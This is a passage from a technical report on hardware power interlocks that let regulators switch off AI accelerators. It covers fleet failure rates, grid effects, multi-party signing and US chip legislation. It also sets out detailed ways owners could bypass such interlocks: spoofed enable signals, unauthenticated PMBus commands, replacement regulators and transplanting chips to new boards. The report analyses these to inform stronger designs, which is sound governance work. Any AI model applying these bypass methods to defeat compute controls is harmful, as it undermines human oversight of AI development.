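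Some licensing proposals slow the chip down instead of stopping it. Ansari cites a RAND scheme in which a GPU without a licence falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. This would keep diagnostic software running and make mistakes less disruptive. A power interlock could slow the chip this way only by relying on the accelerator's own power-management circuits, which the owner may be able to alter, so throttling is useful as a warning stage but not as the final state.

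### Modules that fail and stop accelerators by mistake

A broken module gives no warning. Suppose that 100,000 accelerators have one module each, and that a module fails on average once in a million hours. That is a good record for an electronic device, equal to 114 years of continuous operation. But across the whole fleet, a module fails every ten hours:

1,000,000 hours / 100,000 modules = 10 hours

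That is about 876 failures a year, slightly below the 1 per cent rate in the earlier example, and tolerable for the fleet as a whole. But if a single training job uses all 100,000 accelerators, every failure interrupts the whole job. If saving a checkpoint takes c minutes and interruptions come every M minutes on average, a standard approximation puts the best interval between checkpoints at √(2cM) minutes and the share of time lost at √(2c/M). With c = 1 and M = 600, the job should save about every 35 minutes and loses nearly 6 per cent of its time, not counting restarts. In practice these failures would add less than that to the job's losses, because accelerators themselves fail more often than this, so the job would already be saving its state more frequently.

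Spare modules would prevent most wrong stops. The table compares four arrangements, assuming that technicians replace a failed module within 24 hours, that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of forcing any one module to consent, and that failures and forced consent are each independent between modules.

| Modules per accelerator | Consent needed from | Average time between wrong stops in the fleet | Attacker's chance of success |
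|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 hours | 1% |
| 2 | Either | 24 years | 2% |
| 2 | Both | 5 hours | 0.01% |
| 3 | Any 2 | 8 years | 0.03% |

Adding a second module that can consent alone nearly eliminates wrong stops but doubles the attacker's chances of success. Requiring consent from two of three modules reduces both risks compared with a single module, but it takes 300,000 modules and a voting circuit on every board. The voting circuit is a new weak point because an attacker who controls its output can bypass the modules.

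The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If the three modules are identical, a technique that defeats one will probably defeat all of them, and the attacker's chance goes back towards 1 per cent. A firmware fault could also stop all three at once. Petrie recommends several different designs within each chip for this reason. The same advice would apply to the modules, although different designs cost more to develop and audit.

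A cheaper remedy is a separate timer that keeps the power on for, say, 15 minutes after a module fails, so that the job can save its work. The timer would have to be limited to one start per valid permission. Otherwise an owner could keep the accelerator running indefinitely by unplugging the module and reconnecting it every 14 minutes to reset the timer.

### Switching off 140 megawatts

At 1.4 kW each, 100,000 accelerators draw 140 MW. If all their permissions expire in the same instant, that load vanishes from the grid within milliseconds, and the load from cooling falls soon afterwards. Generators keep turning out the same power for a moment, so they speed up and the grid's frequency rises. The initial rate is:

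df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost load and S is the capacity of the running generators. H, typically 4, is the number of seconds for which the generators' spinning parts could supply that capacity from stored energy. On a 60 Hz grid with 500,000 MW of generators, losing 140 MW raises the frequency by 0.002 Hz per second, which is negligible. With 5,000 MW, roughly a small country's grid, the rate is 0.2 Hz per second. If a data centre ran on 200 MW of its own generators, the frequency would rise by 5 Hz per second, and the generators' protective relays would probably shut them down.

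A much larger loss of load has already happened by accident. According to a January 2025 incident review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, a failed lightning arrester in the eastern United States led to six faults on a transmission line within 82 seconds on 10 July 2024, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre load switched itself to backup power. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, but the voltage also rose, and grid operators had to bring it back down. A cut of 140 MW is less than a tenth of the 2024 loss, but a refusal that stopped a million accelerators in one region at once would be about the same size as that loss.

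AI training also makes the load swing in normal operation, because accelerators draw less power while they exchange results. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by Choukse and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, examines remedies that include making accelerators do useless work during these pauses and adding batteries. Useless work would not soften the drop in load when an interlock cuts power, since an accelerator without a core supply cannot draw any power. Batteries could soften it if they are upstream of the interlock and can absorb the surplus.

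The simplest protection is to let permissions expire at different times. With the one-day permissions described above, modules that renew at random moments would switch off their accelerators over a 12-hour period after a refusal, at about two per second. Expiry times could still bunch together after a site-wide restart, when every module requests a permission within the same few minutes. The authority should therefore vary the length of each permission slightly. The modules should also stagger restarts, because 140 MW of load arriving at once is no easier for a grid to handle than the same load disappearing at once.

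### Who can refuse

Whoever issues the permissions can shut down the accelerators by not issuing new ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as the purpose of offline licensing, since a national regulator or treaty body could halt AI development even after the hardware is in use. This power is also the main objection for a state that depends on those accelerators. Its hospitals, banks and armed forces may rely on the same hardware as its AI developers, and a rival that controlled the permissions could threaten to stop all of it during an unrelated dispute. Ansari considers remote disablement technically achievable with further research but politically speculative, because many states would not accept one party holding such leverage.

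The usual reply is that several parties should share control. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two thirds. How well this answers the objection depends on how many parties hold keys and how many must sign. With n keyholders and k signatures needed for a permission, any k keyholders can keep the accelerators running, and any n − k + 1 can stop them by withholding their signatures.

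Requiring every party to sign gives each one a veto over the others' computing. Ansari mentions proposals that would require consensus among several jurisdictions before anyone could disable a chip. A deadman's switch can only provide this if permissions are easy to obtain. With five parties, if at least four must agree to a shutdown, any two can grant a permission, so a violator needs only one ally. Requiring three signatures is the most balanced rule for five parties, because it takes three to grant a permission or to block one.

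Two rivals have no such middle option if they hold the only keys. If both must sign, each can shut down the other's accelerators by refusing. If either signature is enough, each can license its own accelerators, and the interlock restrains neither side. A bilateral agreement would therefore need other key holders whom both sides trust, but the difficulty of finding trusted third parties was one reason for turning to hardware. These key holders would have a smaller job than inspectors, though, because they would only decide whether to sign and would not see models or data.

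Shared control also has to work when a party does not respond. If each of five parties is unreachable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a rule that requires all five signatures fails 4.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.001 per cent for a rule that requires any three. Ansari lists unresponsive signatories, key management and signatory selection among the open problems of multi-party control, and reports that no prototype exists.

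The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit a built-in off-switch to disable American chips everywhere. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access, in which a researcher found a serious flaw a year later. Stealing the signing keys for a deadman's switch would not let an attacker disable chips, because the keys can only grant permissions. To stop the accelerators, an attacker would have to block permissions for longer than the modules allow, or destroy every copy of the keys. Petrie notes that losing all the keys would permanently disable chips with built-in off-switches, and recommends keeping backups in several countries. With external modules, the parties could recover by fitting new ones.

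### Nvidia, China and the US Congress on remote disabling

Nvidia publicly rejects the idea. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In private, Nvidia seems more flexible about tracking chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him they could implement location checks. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account does not cover switching chips off.

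China's objections date from at least July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks, including possible remote shutdown, in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such function. More recently, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's criticism of three export-control measures that US legislators want to add to the annual defence bill. China was criticising the restrictions in general.

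One of the three measures is the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to verify that AI chips have not been diverted. The original Senate version would also have required the government to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law read as a step towards mandatory kill switches. Legislators have since moved away from this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June the bill's sponsor offered an amendment to the defence bill (Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). It states that the section does not direct the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

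The June text of the Act states only what the section does not order the Secretary to do. It does not forbid chip makers from building an off-switch or the government from seeking one under another law, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, describes this kind of wording as a prohibition. The text also exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not provide the mutual restraint that an agreement between states needs.

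In early December 2026 the chip measures were close to passing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled his support. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the measures needed to join the defence bill, whose text was due within days. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version the House committee approved would let the Commerce Department choose between location signals, inspections and other checks. None of these would stop an accelerator, so a power interlock would need a separate mandate, and China would be unlikely to accept an interlock that only Washington could operate.

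## Rewiring the board around the module

An external power interlock is weakest at its output. The module passes on the result of its permission check as a voltage on a wire, and an owner with access to the board can supply that voltage from another source, however thorough the check is.

### A voltage carries no proof of origin

A regulator starts when the voltage on its enable pin passes a threshold, whatever produced that voltage. The module might supply 3.3 V after checking a permission signed by five governments, but the regulator would also start if another part of the board supplied 3.3 V without any check. New regulators with security functions work the same way. Texas Instruments' *TPS544C27 4V to 18V Input, 35A, Buck Converter With SVID and PMBus®* describes one whose output starts whenever its enable pin goes high.

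Stronger cryptography in the module does not protect against rewiring, because it secures the module's decision only until the module converts that decision into a voltage. Petrie calculates that, with 128-bit random numbers, the chance of a new request matching an old permission is about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion permissions. Forging a signature is also infeasible. But an owner who controls the enable wire needs no permission, so has no reason to reuse an old one or forge a new one. Longer keys, more signatories and voting modules make the module's decision harder to corrupt, but they don't make the module harder to bypass.

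The module could still detect and report whether the accelerator draws power without authorization. That would be useful evidence, but the module could not stop the accelerator, because its only control is to withhold authorization, which it has already done.

Petrie's design for off-switches inside the chip avoids this problem because it has no single output to imitate. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the die. Each block checks permissions itself and performs an essential operation, such as routing data, with the checking transistors right next to the working ones. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip, whereas an external interlock has one output per accelerator, which an owner has to defeat only once. O'Gara and colleagues warn that tampering is a risk at the connections between AI chips and other components, and that protection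 has to cover the whole system.

### Input switches and digital commands

A switch on the input supply has the same weakness. It can block current only along its own path, so if the owner wires a parallel path from the supply to the accelerator, the accelerator receives power even when the switch is open.

A competent electronics workshop could install this bypass, although it has somewhat greater drawbacks than a false enable signal. The parallel path has to carry the accelerator's whole input current, so it needs a thicker conductor, which is harder to hide. If the switch is also the board's hot-swap controller, bypassing it removes the protection against start-up surges and short circuits, and the owner might destroy an expensive accelerator.

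An ordinary digital command, like a voltage level, doesn't identify its sender. The PMBus message that turns a regulator on includes an error check, but any device on the bus can compute it. In the Supermicro attack described earlier, the regulators accepted voltage commands without authenticating the sender (Chen and Oswald, 2023, *PMFault*).

An unauthenticated bus is easier to attack at scale than an exposed wire, because software can send the same command to every server in a data centre, while a technician has to rewire each board individually. The 400 working years in the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators would shrink to the time needed to develop and test the software.

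### Burying the wire

The simplest remedy is to route the consent wire through the board's inner copper layers, so that a technician has to cut into the board to reach it. This makes rewiring slower and riskier, because the same layers carry power and high-speed data.

The protection is weaker than it looks for a large fleet, because the owner has to work out the layout only once. If the initial study takes D hours, the work on each board takes c hours, and the owner has N identical boards, then:

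average time per board = D / N + c

If specialists spend 2,000 hours studying the board, that adds only 1.2 minutes per board across 100,000 boards. The owner might also get the board's drawings from the manufacturer and skip most of the study. The total therefore depends mainly on c, the working time per board. If burying the wire raises c from half an hour to four hours, the total for the fleet rises from about 25 to 200 working years. The 2,000 technicians from the earlier example could still finish in 25 working days.

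A buried wire has to connect to a component at each end. If the wire is hard to reach, an attacker can instead target the regulator's controller or the logic gate that combines the consent signal with the board's own power-good signal. The designer could bury the gate too, or build it into a larger chip, but its output would still be a voltage level.

### A signal that keeps changing

The module could send a changing signal instead of a steady one. A regular pulse is not enough, because any cheap oscillator can produce one. The signal has to depend on a secret. For example, the module and a receiver near the regulator could share a secret key K and a counter n that increases every second. Each second the module would send

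code = MAC(K, n)

where MAC is a message authentication code, a short value that nobody can practically compute without the key. The receiver would compute the same value and keep the regulator on only while the codes match. A recording of yesterday's codes would be useless because the counter has moved on, and if the codes stopped, the receiver would turn the regulator off.

This gives the signal a proof of origin, but an ordinary regulator cannot check it. If a separate receiver chip does the checking, it has to convert the result into a steady enable voltage, and an attacker can target that output instead. The vulnerable wire is now shorter and closer to the regulator, which helps only if that makes it easier to protect.

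Existing power sequencers, the chips that turn on a board's supplies in the right order, have the same limitation. Texas Instruments (2025) documents two that let a designer choose which bus commands require a password, which can stop unauthorised software from changing the start-up order. But the sequencers still control the regulators through plain enable pins, and a fixed password is weaker than a changing code because anyone who learns it can reuse it.

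Removing the weak wire requires the chip that checks the code to also control the regulator's switching. *Emerging Trends in Automotive Fabrics and Data Security* (Zhao, 2025) proposes something close to this for cars. In this design from Monolithic Power Systems, a maker of power chips, the chip that powers a car's memory would perform a cryptographic handshake with both the processor and the memory, and allow access to the memory only if the handshake succeeded. The design is only a proposal, but it shows that a power-chip maker considers the combination worth building. An accelerator interlock would also have to repeat the check for as long as the accelerator ran.

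In a large core supply, the next target would be the signals from the controller to its power stages. Like an enable signal, these carry no proof of origin, but they are much harder to imitate because the controller continually adjusts them to the load. To replace them, an owner would need a working controller for that accelerator, which would mean replacing part of the regulator rather than just rewiring the board.

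### Which regulators authenticate commands

Regulators with some cryptographic protection are now on sale, but they don't do what an interlock needs. A Texas Instruments overview (2021, revised October 2024) lists four regulators with security features. Two of them require a "passkey", a 16-bit number with 65,536 possible values, to change the write protection or the stored settings. The regulator allows three wrong attempts per power cycle, which is a serious obstacle to a remote attacker but a smaller one to an owner who can cycle the power.

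The other two, the TPS544C27 and TPS544E27, have what Texas Instruments calls Level 2 security. Each holds a 32-byte secret key, which it uses for attestation and authenticated updates. In attestation, the regulator computes a code from the key and its stored settings, and the server compares this with the expected code to confirm that the regulator is genuine and correctly configured. In authenticated updates, the regulator accepts new settings only with a valid code. Texas Instruments still listed the TPS544C27 as a preproduction part in February 2026, but its *TPS544E27 4V to 18V Input, 40A Buck Converter With SVID and PMBus®* (2024), revised in June 2026, is labeled "production data".

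At least one regulator sold in 2026 authenticates changes to its settings. Texas Instruments does not say that it also authenticates the ordinary command to turn on, or that it turns off when authenticated messages stop arriving. Attestation does not help either, because the regulator never checks the module.

The regulator also delivers only 40 A, far less than a core supply needs. A designer could use it for one of the accelerator's smaller supplies, since the processor will not run properly if any essential supply is missing. But an owner can replace a 40 A supply much more easily than the core supply, so this would give up the main advantage of controlling the regulators.

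The large controllers that run core supplies seem to be further behind. In March, Infineon (2026) announced new controllers for AI platforms, listing four digital protocols and several protective and diagnostic features, but no authentication of commands. Existing controllers may not stop when their settings are corrupt. A Texas Instruments engineer told Sawada in *TPS53689*, a thread on the company's support forum, that the TPS53689 controller checks its stored settings for errors at power-on. If the check fails, the controller reports a fault but can still turn on its output, using the settings in its memory. This makes sense for a server, where an unnecessary shutdown is expensive, but an interlock would need the controller to stay off.

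The optional security functions in PMBus 1.5 may make command authentication more common. *APEC 2027 Industry Session Proposal* (Quinn and Swenson, 2026) outlines a talk by an Intel engineer on the new commands, which would let a designer restrict particular commands to specific devices, such as a verification module. For an interlock, the regulator would also have to ignore its plain enable pin unless the module had authorised it, shut down when the authorisation expired, and refuse any change to these rules.

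Who holds the key matters as much as what the regulator checks. If the regulator and the module share a secret key, the board's owner must not have it. Each regulator would also need its own key, because otherwise extracting the key from one would unlock the whole fleet. Alternatively, the regulator could store only a public key and check signatures. It would then hold no secret to extract, but the owner must be unable to substitute a different public key. In either case, an owner could still try to replace the regulator with one that checks nothing.

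Like the server security chips described earlier, these functions protect the owner from intruders. Microchip's *OCP Power Supply*, a reference design for server power supplies, offers protection from "remote digital attacks". Davis's *The silent dependency*, a paper from the security company NCC Group, recommends signed regulator firmware and separate, restricted networks for power management. A restricted network does not keep out the owner who administers it, so the normal customers for power chips may not demand the features an interlock needs.

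### Comparing the bypasses

The table compares ways to bypass an interlock while leaving the original regulators in place. The times are rough estimates for trained staff who have already prepared a method.

| Bypass | Skill | Time per board | Reversible? | Visible to an inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated digital command | Firmware engineer | Seconds, on many boards at once | Yes, within seconds | No physical trace; altered settings may show |
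| False signal on an exposed enable wire | Electronics technician | Minutes to an hour | Mostly, with small marks | Yes, in a close comparison with an original board |
| False signal on a buried wire | Specialist in board repair | Several hours, with some boards ruined | Rarely | Yes, because of damage to the board; X-rays may help |
| Parallel path around an input switch | Technician used to high currents | About an hour | Mostly | Usually easy to see |
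| Stolen key for a changing signal or an authenticated regulator | Specialist laboratory | Weeks for the first; minutes for the rest if they share a key | Yes | Possibly no trace on the other boards |

A covert violator would probably choose the digital command if the regulators accept it, because it is fast and leaves the board unchanged. An overt violator would choose whichever method restores the most accelerators per day. The designer should therefore prioritize authenticating commands, even though the enable wire is the more obvious weakness.

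Whether a bypass can be undone can matter more than how visible it is. An inspector could test an interlock by withholding consent and checking that the accelerator loses power, but an owner with advance notice could undo a reversible bypass before the test. Small wiring changes are also hard to interpret, because honest repairs leave fresh solder too. An inspector would need a reference board, photographs taken at installation and a record of every repair to tell a bypass from a repair.

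Ansari expects that some attackers could carry out physical attacks on mechanisms built into chips, but only on selected devices, not on an industrial scale. Rewiring a board is easier to scale up because every electronics factory already has the skills and can divide the work into simple, repeatable steps.

### Rented machines

All the wiring bypasses require physical access to the board. A customer who rents accelerators over the internet doesn't have that access, so an interlock may still work against them even if its enable wire is fully exposed. They could bypass it only through software, which the industry's security functions are suited to blocking. Authenticated updates and a management bus that customers cannot reach would remove most of the risk.

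The interlock adds less in this setting because the cloud provider can already end a customer's access or switch off the server. Its main benefit is that it works independently of the server's software, so it could still cut power if a customer had taken control of the machine or locked out the provider's administrators. It could also stop a provider from secretly continuing to serve a forbidden customer, but only if the provider doesn't rewire the board to bypass it.

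Physical possession therefore matters more than legal ownership. If a company keeps its accelerators in another firm's locked building, that firm's staff could alter them even though the company itself may be unable to. A state can also seize a foreign cloud provider's machines on its territory. Its technicians can then work on the boards directly, and the security of an interlock that was adequate against remote customers depends on how hard its wiring is to bypass.

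## Replacing the regulators or the whole board

A regulator that starts only when it receives a valid code from the verification module would defeat a forged enable signal. However, the owner can power the accelerator from a different regulator. Neither the new regulator nor the chip checks for a code, so the module no longer controls the accelerator's power.

### A chip runs on any suitable supply

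An unmodified accelerator chip needs the right voltages, applied in the right order at start-up, with enough current at each. The signals it exchanges with its core regulator set the voltage and indicate when the output is steady. They don't identify the regulator or show that a verification module has authorised power, so any regulator that follows the same signalling convention can exchange them with the chip.

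NVIDIA has sold the same chip on boards with different power designs. Its A100, from 2020, came as a 400 W server module and as a 250 W card for standard PCIe slots. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Announces PCIe A100 Accelerator*, the card should deliver about 90 per cent of the module's performance on work that uses a single GPU. A replacement supply therefore need not match the original, because an owner who could deliver only 250 W would lose about a tenth of the performance on such work. However, NVIDIA designed both boards, so this doesn't prove that an outsider could build another.

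The A100 can also work without the "CEC", a secondary chip that provides an additional hardware root of trust (a component on which other security checks rely). Lenovo lists one version of the card without it.

A manufacturer could write firmware that prevents the accelerator from starting until its regulator proves its identity. The check would then run inside the accelerator chip, so its strength would depend on how well the chip protects its firmware. Petrie and Aarne warn that attackers can get unauthorised firmware past some chips by disturbing the voltage while the chip checks a signature. An owner who builds the power supply controls that voltage. The off-switches that Petrie proposes would not depend on a trusted regulator.

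### Regulators from other makers

Power components are interchangeable for commercial reasons. NVIDIA's *OpenVReg* (Open Voltage Regulator) standard fixes the package, pin layout and basic functions of low-voltage regulators so that parts from several makers fit the same place on a board. NVIDIA wants to reduce cost and the risk of shortages. Makers can add features that don't conflict with the basic set, so a regulator with authentication could comply with the standard, but an owner could replace it with a compliant regulator without authentication.

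Alpha and Omega Semiconductor makes a compliant controller for boards with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. Electronic Design's *PWM Controller Tailored for AI Server and Graphics Cards* lists it at $1.20 each in batches of a thousand. The controller keeps the output voltage accurate to 1 per cent and can run up to 12 power stages. Twelve stages would carry about 1,050 A at the 88 A peak per phase in the Analog Devices design described earlier.

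Some data-centre accelerators may still have no drop-in substitute for their core regulator. The controllers in NVIDIA's list have at most four phases, and the Alpha and Omega part reaches 12 stages only by driving three from each output. A 2,000 A supply needs more stages, and its controller may come in a package that only one company makes. A board designer could choose such a package to make a swap harder. The owner would then have to replace more of the power circuit, or the whole board.

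In 2017 the graphics-card maker EVGA sold a separate circuit board, the EPOWER V, that replaced a graphics card's entire core regulator. The $200 board took 12 V from an ordinary computer power supply and delivered about 600 A at up to 2 V, with a second output for memory. Its customers were overclockers, hobbyists who run processors beyond their rated speed, often cooled with liquid nitrogen, and need more power than a card's own regulator can supply. It was the fifth version of the design, and EVGA had sold a few hundred of the fourth, according to xDevs, a hardware engineering site.

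The EPOWER V shows that a GPU can run on a regulator its maker did not provide, even at higher loads than the original regulator allowed. But GPUs of that period drew only a little over 200 A. Supplying the 2,250 A calculated earlier for an 1,800 W accelerator would take four EPOWER boards, which would all have to sit within a few centimetres of the chip and share the load evenly. A data centre would also need thousands of accelerators to run this way for years, whereas an overclocker only needs one card to last through a benchmark.

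### Graphics chips on new boards

Chinese workshops have gone further and moved GPUs to new boards. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* describes an early case, in which workers took the processor and memory chips off gaming cards and put them on boards with coolers suited to servers. Later versions increased the memory from 24 to 48 GB, which makes the card more useful for AI.

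Suppliers now sell the new board as a kit. In Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules turn Nvidia RTX 4090 24GB*, a Russian technician moves a GPU and its memory to a $142 board that comes with most other components fitted. Twelve additional memory chips at $24 each bring the total to $430. Finished cards sold for around $3,320 in China, while the unmodified card's original list price was $1,599.

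In each working conversion, the chip runs on the new board's power circuit. The workshops may not have designed those boards from scratch. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* found that one of them strongly resembled boards from NVIDIA's previous generation. An owner evading an interlock could likewise save money by copying the original board and leaving out the interlock.

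Factories have since applied the method to the RTX 5090. TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of Geforce RTX 5090 cards* describes robotic arms removing the chips, machines placing and soldering them on custom boards, and cameras inspecting the results. More footage appeared in October 2026, and Spider's Web's *Potajemne nagranie pokazuje, dlaczego zniknęły karty GeForce RTX 5090. Chciwa prowizorka* (2026) reports that workers were unsoldering the processors and memory from cards by several makers, including NVIDIA. The incentive is strong because the card can cost well over $10,000 in the US, five times its list price, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Leaked Video Shows China Taking Apart Thousands of RTX 5090s*.

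TechPowerUp reports that other Chinese companies have put laptop versions of the RTX 4080 and 4090 on unofficial desktop boards, and did the same with chips from the two previous generations. Those chips have a power limit of 175 W, which makes the boards fairly simple.

Together these cases show that independent workshops can design boards for NVIDIA chips and solder the chips onto them in volume. They don't show the same for a current data-centre accelerator. The RTX 4090 and 5090 draw 450 W and 575 W, and each has a single 16-lane PCIe link. A transplanted accelerator could draw three times as much power and may need several times as many links. The accelerator is simpler in one respect, because its high-bandwidth memory is already inside its package and there is only one large part to move. A 48 GB RTX 4090 conversion involves soldering one processor and 24 memory chips.

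Firmware is another difference. The RTX 4090's firmware checks the GPU's identity at start-up, and the Russian technician relied on a leaked, modified version. Signed firmware can prevent such modifications, as niconiconi concluded in *All GB/s without FLOPS* about the performance limits on NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency-mining card. But replacing a power supply, unlike adding memory, doesn't change the hardware that the firmware manages, so the original signed firmware should still work if the new board looks the same to the chip.

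The CMP 170HX teardown also compared the card's board with leaked A100 schematics and identified it as nearly identical to one version of the A100 board. A party with such schematics could skip much of the design work.

### Adapters and repairs for server accelerators

A server module such as NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, has no standard PCIe connector, but hobbyists can buy an adapter. Oscar Molnar spent a total of £200 putting a V100 in his gaming PC, as he describes in *I Put a Datacenter GPU in My Gaming PC for £200*. Using the V100 and his existing graphics card together, he ran a language model with 27 billion parameters at 32 tokens (word fragments) per second. Hackaday's *Industrial GPU Adapted For The Desktop* and Bild's *Hacking a Server-Grade NVIDIA GPU Into a Home Desktop* also cover his build.

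A similar adapter for the much newer H100 was listed on a Chinese marketplace in March 2024, according to Wccftech's *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA’s Top H100 AI GPUs*. The listing is weaker evidence than Molnar's working machine because it doesn't show how well or how long the adapter runs an H100.

Adapters show that an owner could escape a lock on the baseboard, such as the consent gate in the earlier OAM example, by moving the accelerator to another board. OAM makes this easier because, as Facebook's *Sharing a common form factor for accelerator modules* explains, it was meant to let many kinds of accelerator fit the same systems with little or no redesign. Adapters don't show whether an owner could replace a core supply, because they leave the module's own regulators in place.

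The repair trade shows that people outside NVIDIA's service network can already work on restricted accelerators. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that around a dozen companies were repairing A100s, H100s and other chips that the US had banned from export to China. One repaired up to 500 a month at $1,400 to $2,800 each and had a test room for 256 servers. Another could repair up to 200 a month. The work included finding and fixing faults in circuit boards and memory, and replacing broken parts.

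NVIDIA told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Judging by the number of paying customers, this is probably wrong for at least the A100 and H100. The claim is more plausible for newer systems, whose accelerators depend more on liquid cooling, fast links and coordinated software.

Some shops go beyond repairing the original board. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found Chinese shops salvaging chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs, and met a repairer who considered unsoldering a GPU and replacing its solder balls "no big deal". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown* relays a report that companies were stripping used A100s and H100s and rebuilding them into custom systems. That could mean removing cards from old servers,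 so it is not evidence that anyone moved the chips to new boards.

There is good evidence that each of these skills has been applied to some product, but no documented case of a current 1,000 W accelerator running in volume on boards that an outsider designed. Outsiders had little reason to try this until recently because the original boards had no lock.

### What makes a current accelerator harder

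The first difficulty is supplying enough current, because a core supply of 2,000 A or more needs dozens of power stages close to the package. The power stages and controllers are commercially available, and the owner can study a working original. An ordinary team of power engineers could probably design the circuit, although a hobbyist could not.

Sudden changes in load are harder to handle. Until the regulator catches up with a jump in current, capacitors near the chip have to supply the difference. If the shortfall is I, the delay is t and the permitted voltage drop is ΔV, the necessary capacitance is:

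C = I × t / ΔV

Limiting the voltage drop to 40 mV during a 1,000 A shortfall lasting one microsecond takes 25,000 microfarads of capacitance. Ordinary capacitors can provide that much, but they have to respond quickly and be close to the chip. It helps that the capacitors inside the package and on the die move with the chip. If the design still falls short, the owner can limit the accelerator's power and accept slower computing, as NVIDIA did with the 250 W A100.

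Moving to a new board also means removing the package from the old one. A technician has to melt thousands of solder joints at once without warping the package or harming the memory inside it. Even experienced technicians can cause damage. In Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery*, a repairer renewed the solder under an RTX 5090's processor and then found a new short circuit in the memory supply. The old board can also warp. Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic* describes a donor board from China that warped badly when someone removed its processor, and reports that such warping is very common there. Warping the old board matters little if the owner is discarding it anyway.

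An accelerator's package is larger than a gaming processor's and more prone to uneven heating, so the first attempts would probably ruin some packages. A company could practise on accelerators that have already failed. An owner could instead leave the package in place and rework only the regulators around it, which would avoid this risk but require difficult work in a crowded part of the board.

The fast data links may be the largest obstacle to a new board. For an OAM card, the board would have to carry more than 250 pairs of high-speed wires without distorting the signals. Most of the difficulty is in the layout and testing, and the material is cheap. AIVON's *Deconstructing AI Servers*, a circuit-board supplier's article from the A100 period, puts a 20-layer module board at about 12,000 yuan per square metre. Each board is about 0.03 square metres, so the bare board costs about 360 yuan,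 or $50.

A board with poor links between accelerators could still run smaller models that fit on one accelerator, but accelerators need fast links to train a large model together. A crude bypass could therefore restore much of a fleet's capacity to run models but little of its capacity to train them.

Cooling is easier. If the new board has the same shape as the original, the original cooler should fit. Otherwise the owner needs a new cold plate, a metal block through which coolant flows. Gaming-card workshops already fit different coolers as part of each conversion.

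| Difficulty | Hobbyist | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core current of 2,000 A or more | Usually prohibitive | Manageable with power engineers | Manageable |
| Fast load changes | Prohibitive at full power | Months of design and testing | Months of design and testing |
| Removing the package | Too risky for a single expensive chip | Existing repair firms could do it, with losses | Could train its own staff and accept losses |
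| High-speed links | Prohibitive on a new board | Hard without the original drawings | Feasible, sooner with the drawings |
| Cooling | Manageable for one accelerator | Minor | Minor |
| Chips destroyed | One failure can end the project | An added cost | Tolerable, especially if the chips are otherwise locked |

These judgements apply to a current accelerator with no lock inside its package. A hobbyist would probably fail unless someone else sold a finished board. A company could succeed, but it would need specialist suppliers and many employees who knew about the project, so the law is likely to deter it more than the engineering does. None of these difficulties would stop a state with an electronics industry.

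### What it would cost to bypass 100,000 accelerators

Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each. 3DTested's *Busted 12VHPWR connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU* gives that price for an H200, a 2024 model. Assume that designing and testing a replacement board costs $20 million, and that parts, assembly and installation cost $1,500 per accelerator:

$20 million + 100,000 × $1,500 = $170 million

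The accelerators are worth $3 billion, so the bypass costs 5.7 per cent of their value. The $1,500 is close to the lower end of the Chinese repair fees and several times the $430 in parts for an RTX 4090 conversion, but neither figure includes a new board for a high-power accelerator. The $20 million is a guess. The result is more useful for testing which assumptions matter than as an estimate of the cost.

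If a share y of the chips does not survive, the total cost as a share of the fleet's value is:

F / (N × V) + u / V + y

where F is the design cost, N the number of accelerators, V the value of each and u the cost per unit. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the second-to-last row.

| Assumption | Total cost | Share of the fleet's value |
|---|---|---|
| Base case, no chips destroyed | $170 million | 5.7% |
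| Design costs $100 million | $250 million | 8.3% |
| Each unit costs $5,000 | $520 million | 17% |
| 5% of chips destroyed | $320 million | 11% |
| 20% of chips destroyed | $770 million | 26% |
| $100 million design, $5,000 per unit and 20% destroyed | $1.2 billion | 40% |
| Only 1,000 accelerators | $21.5 million | 72% |

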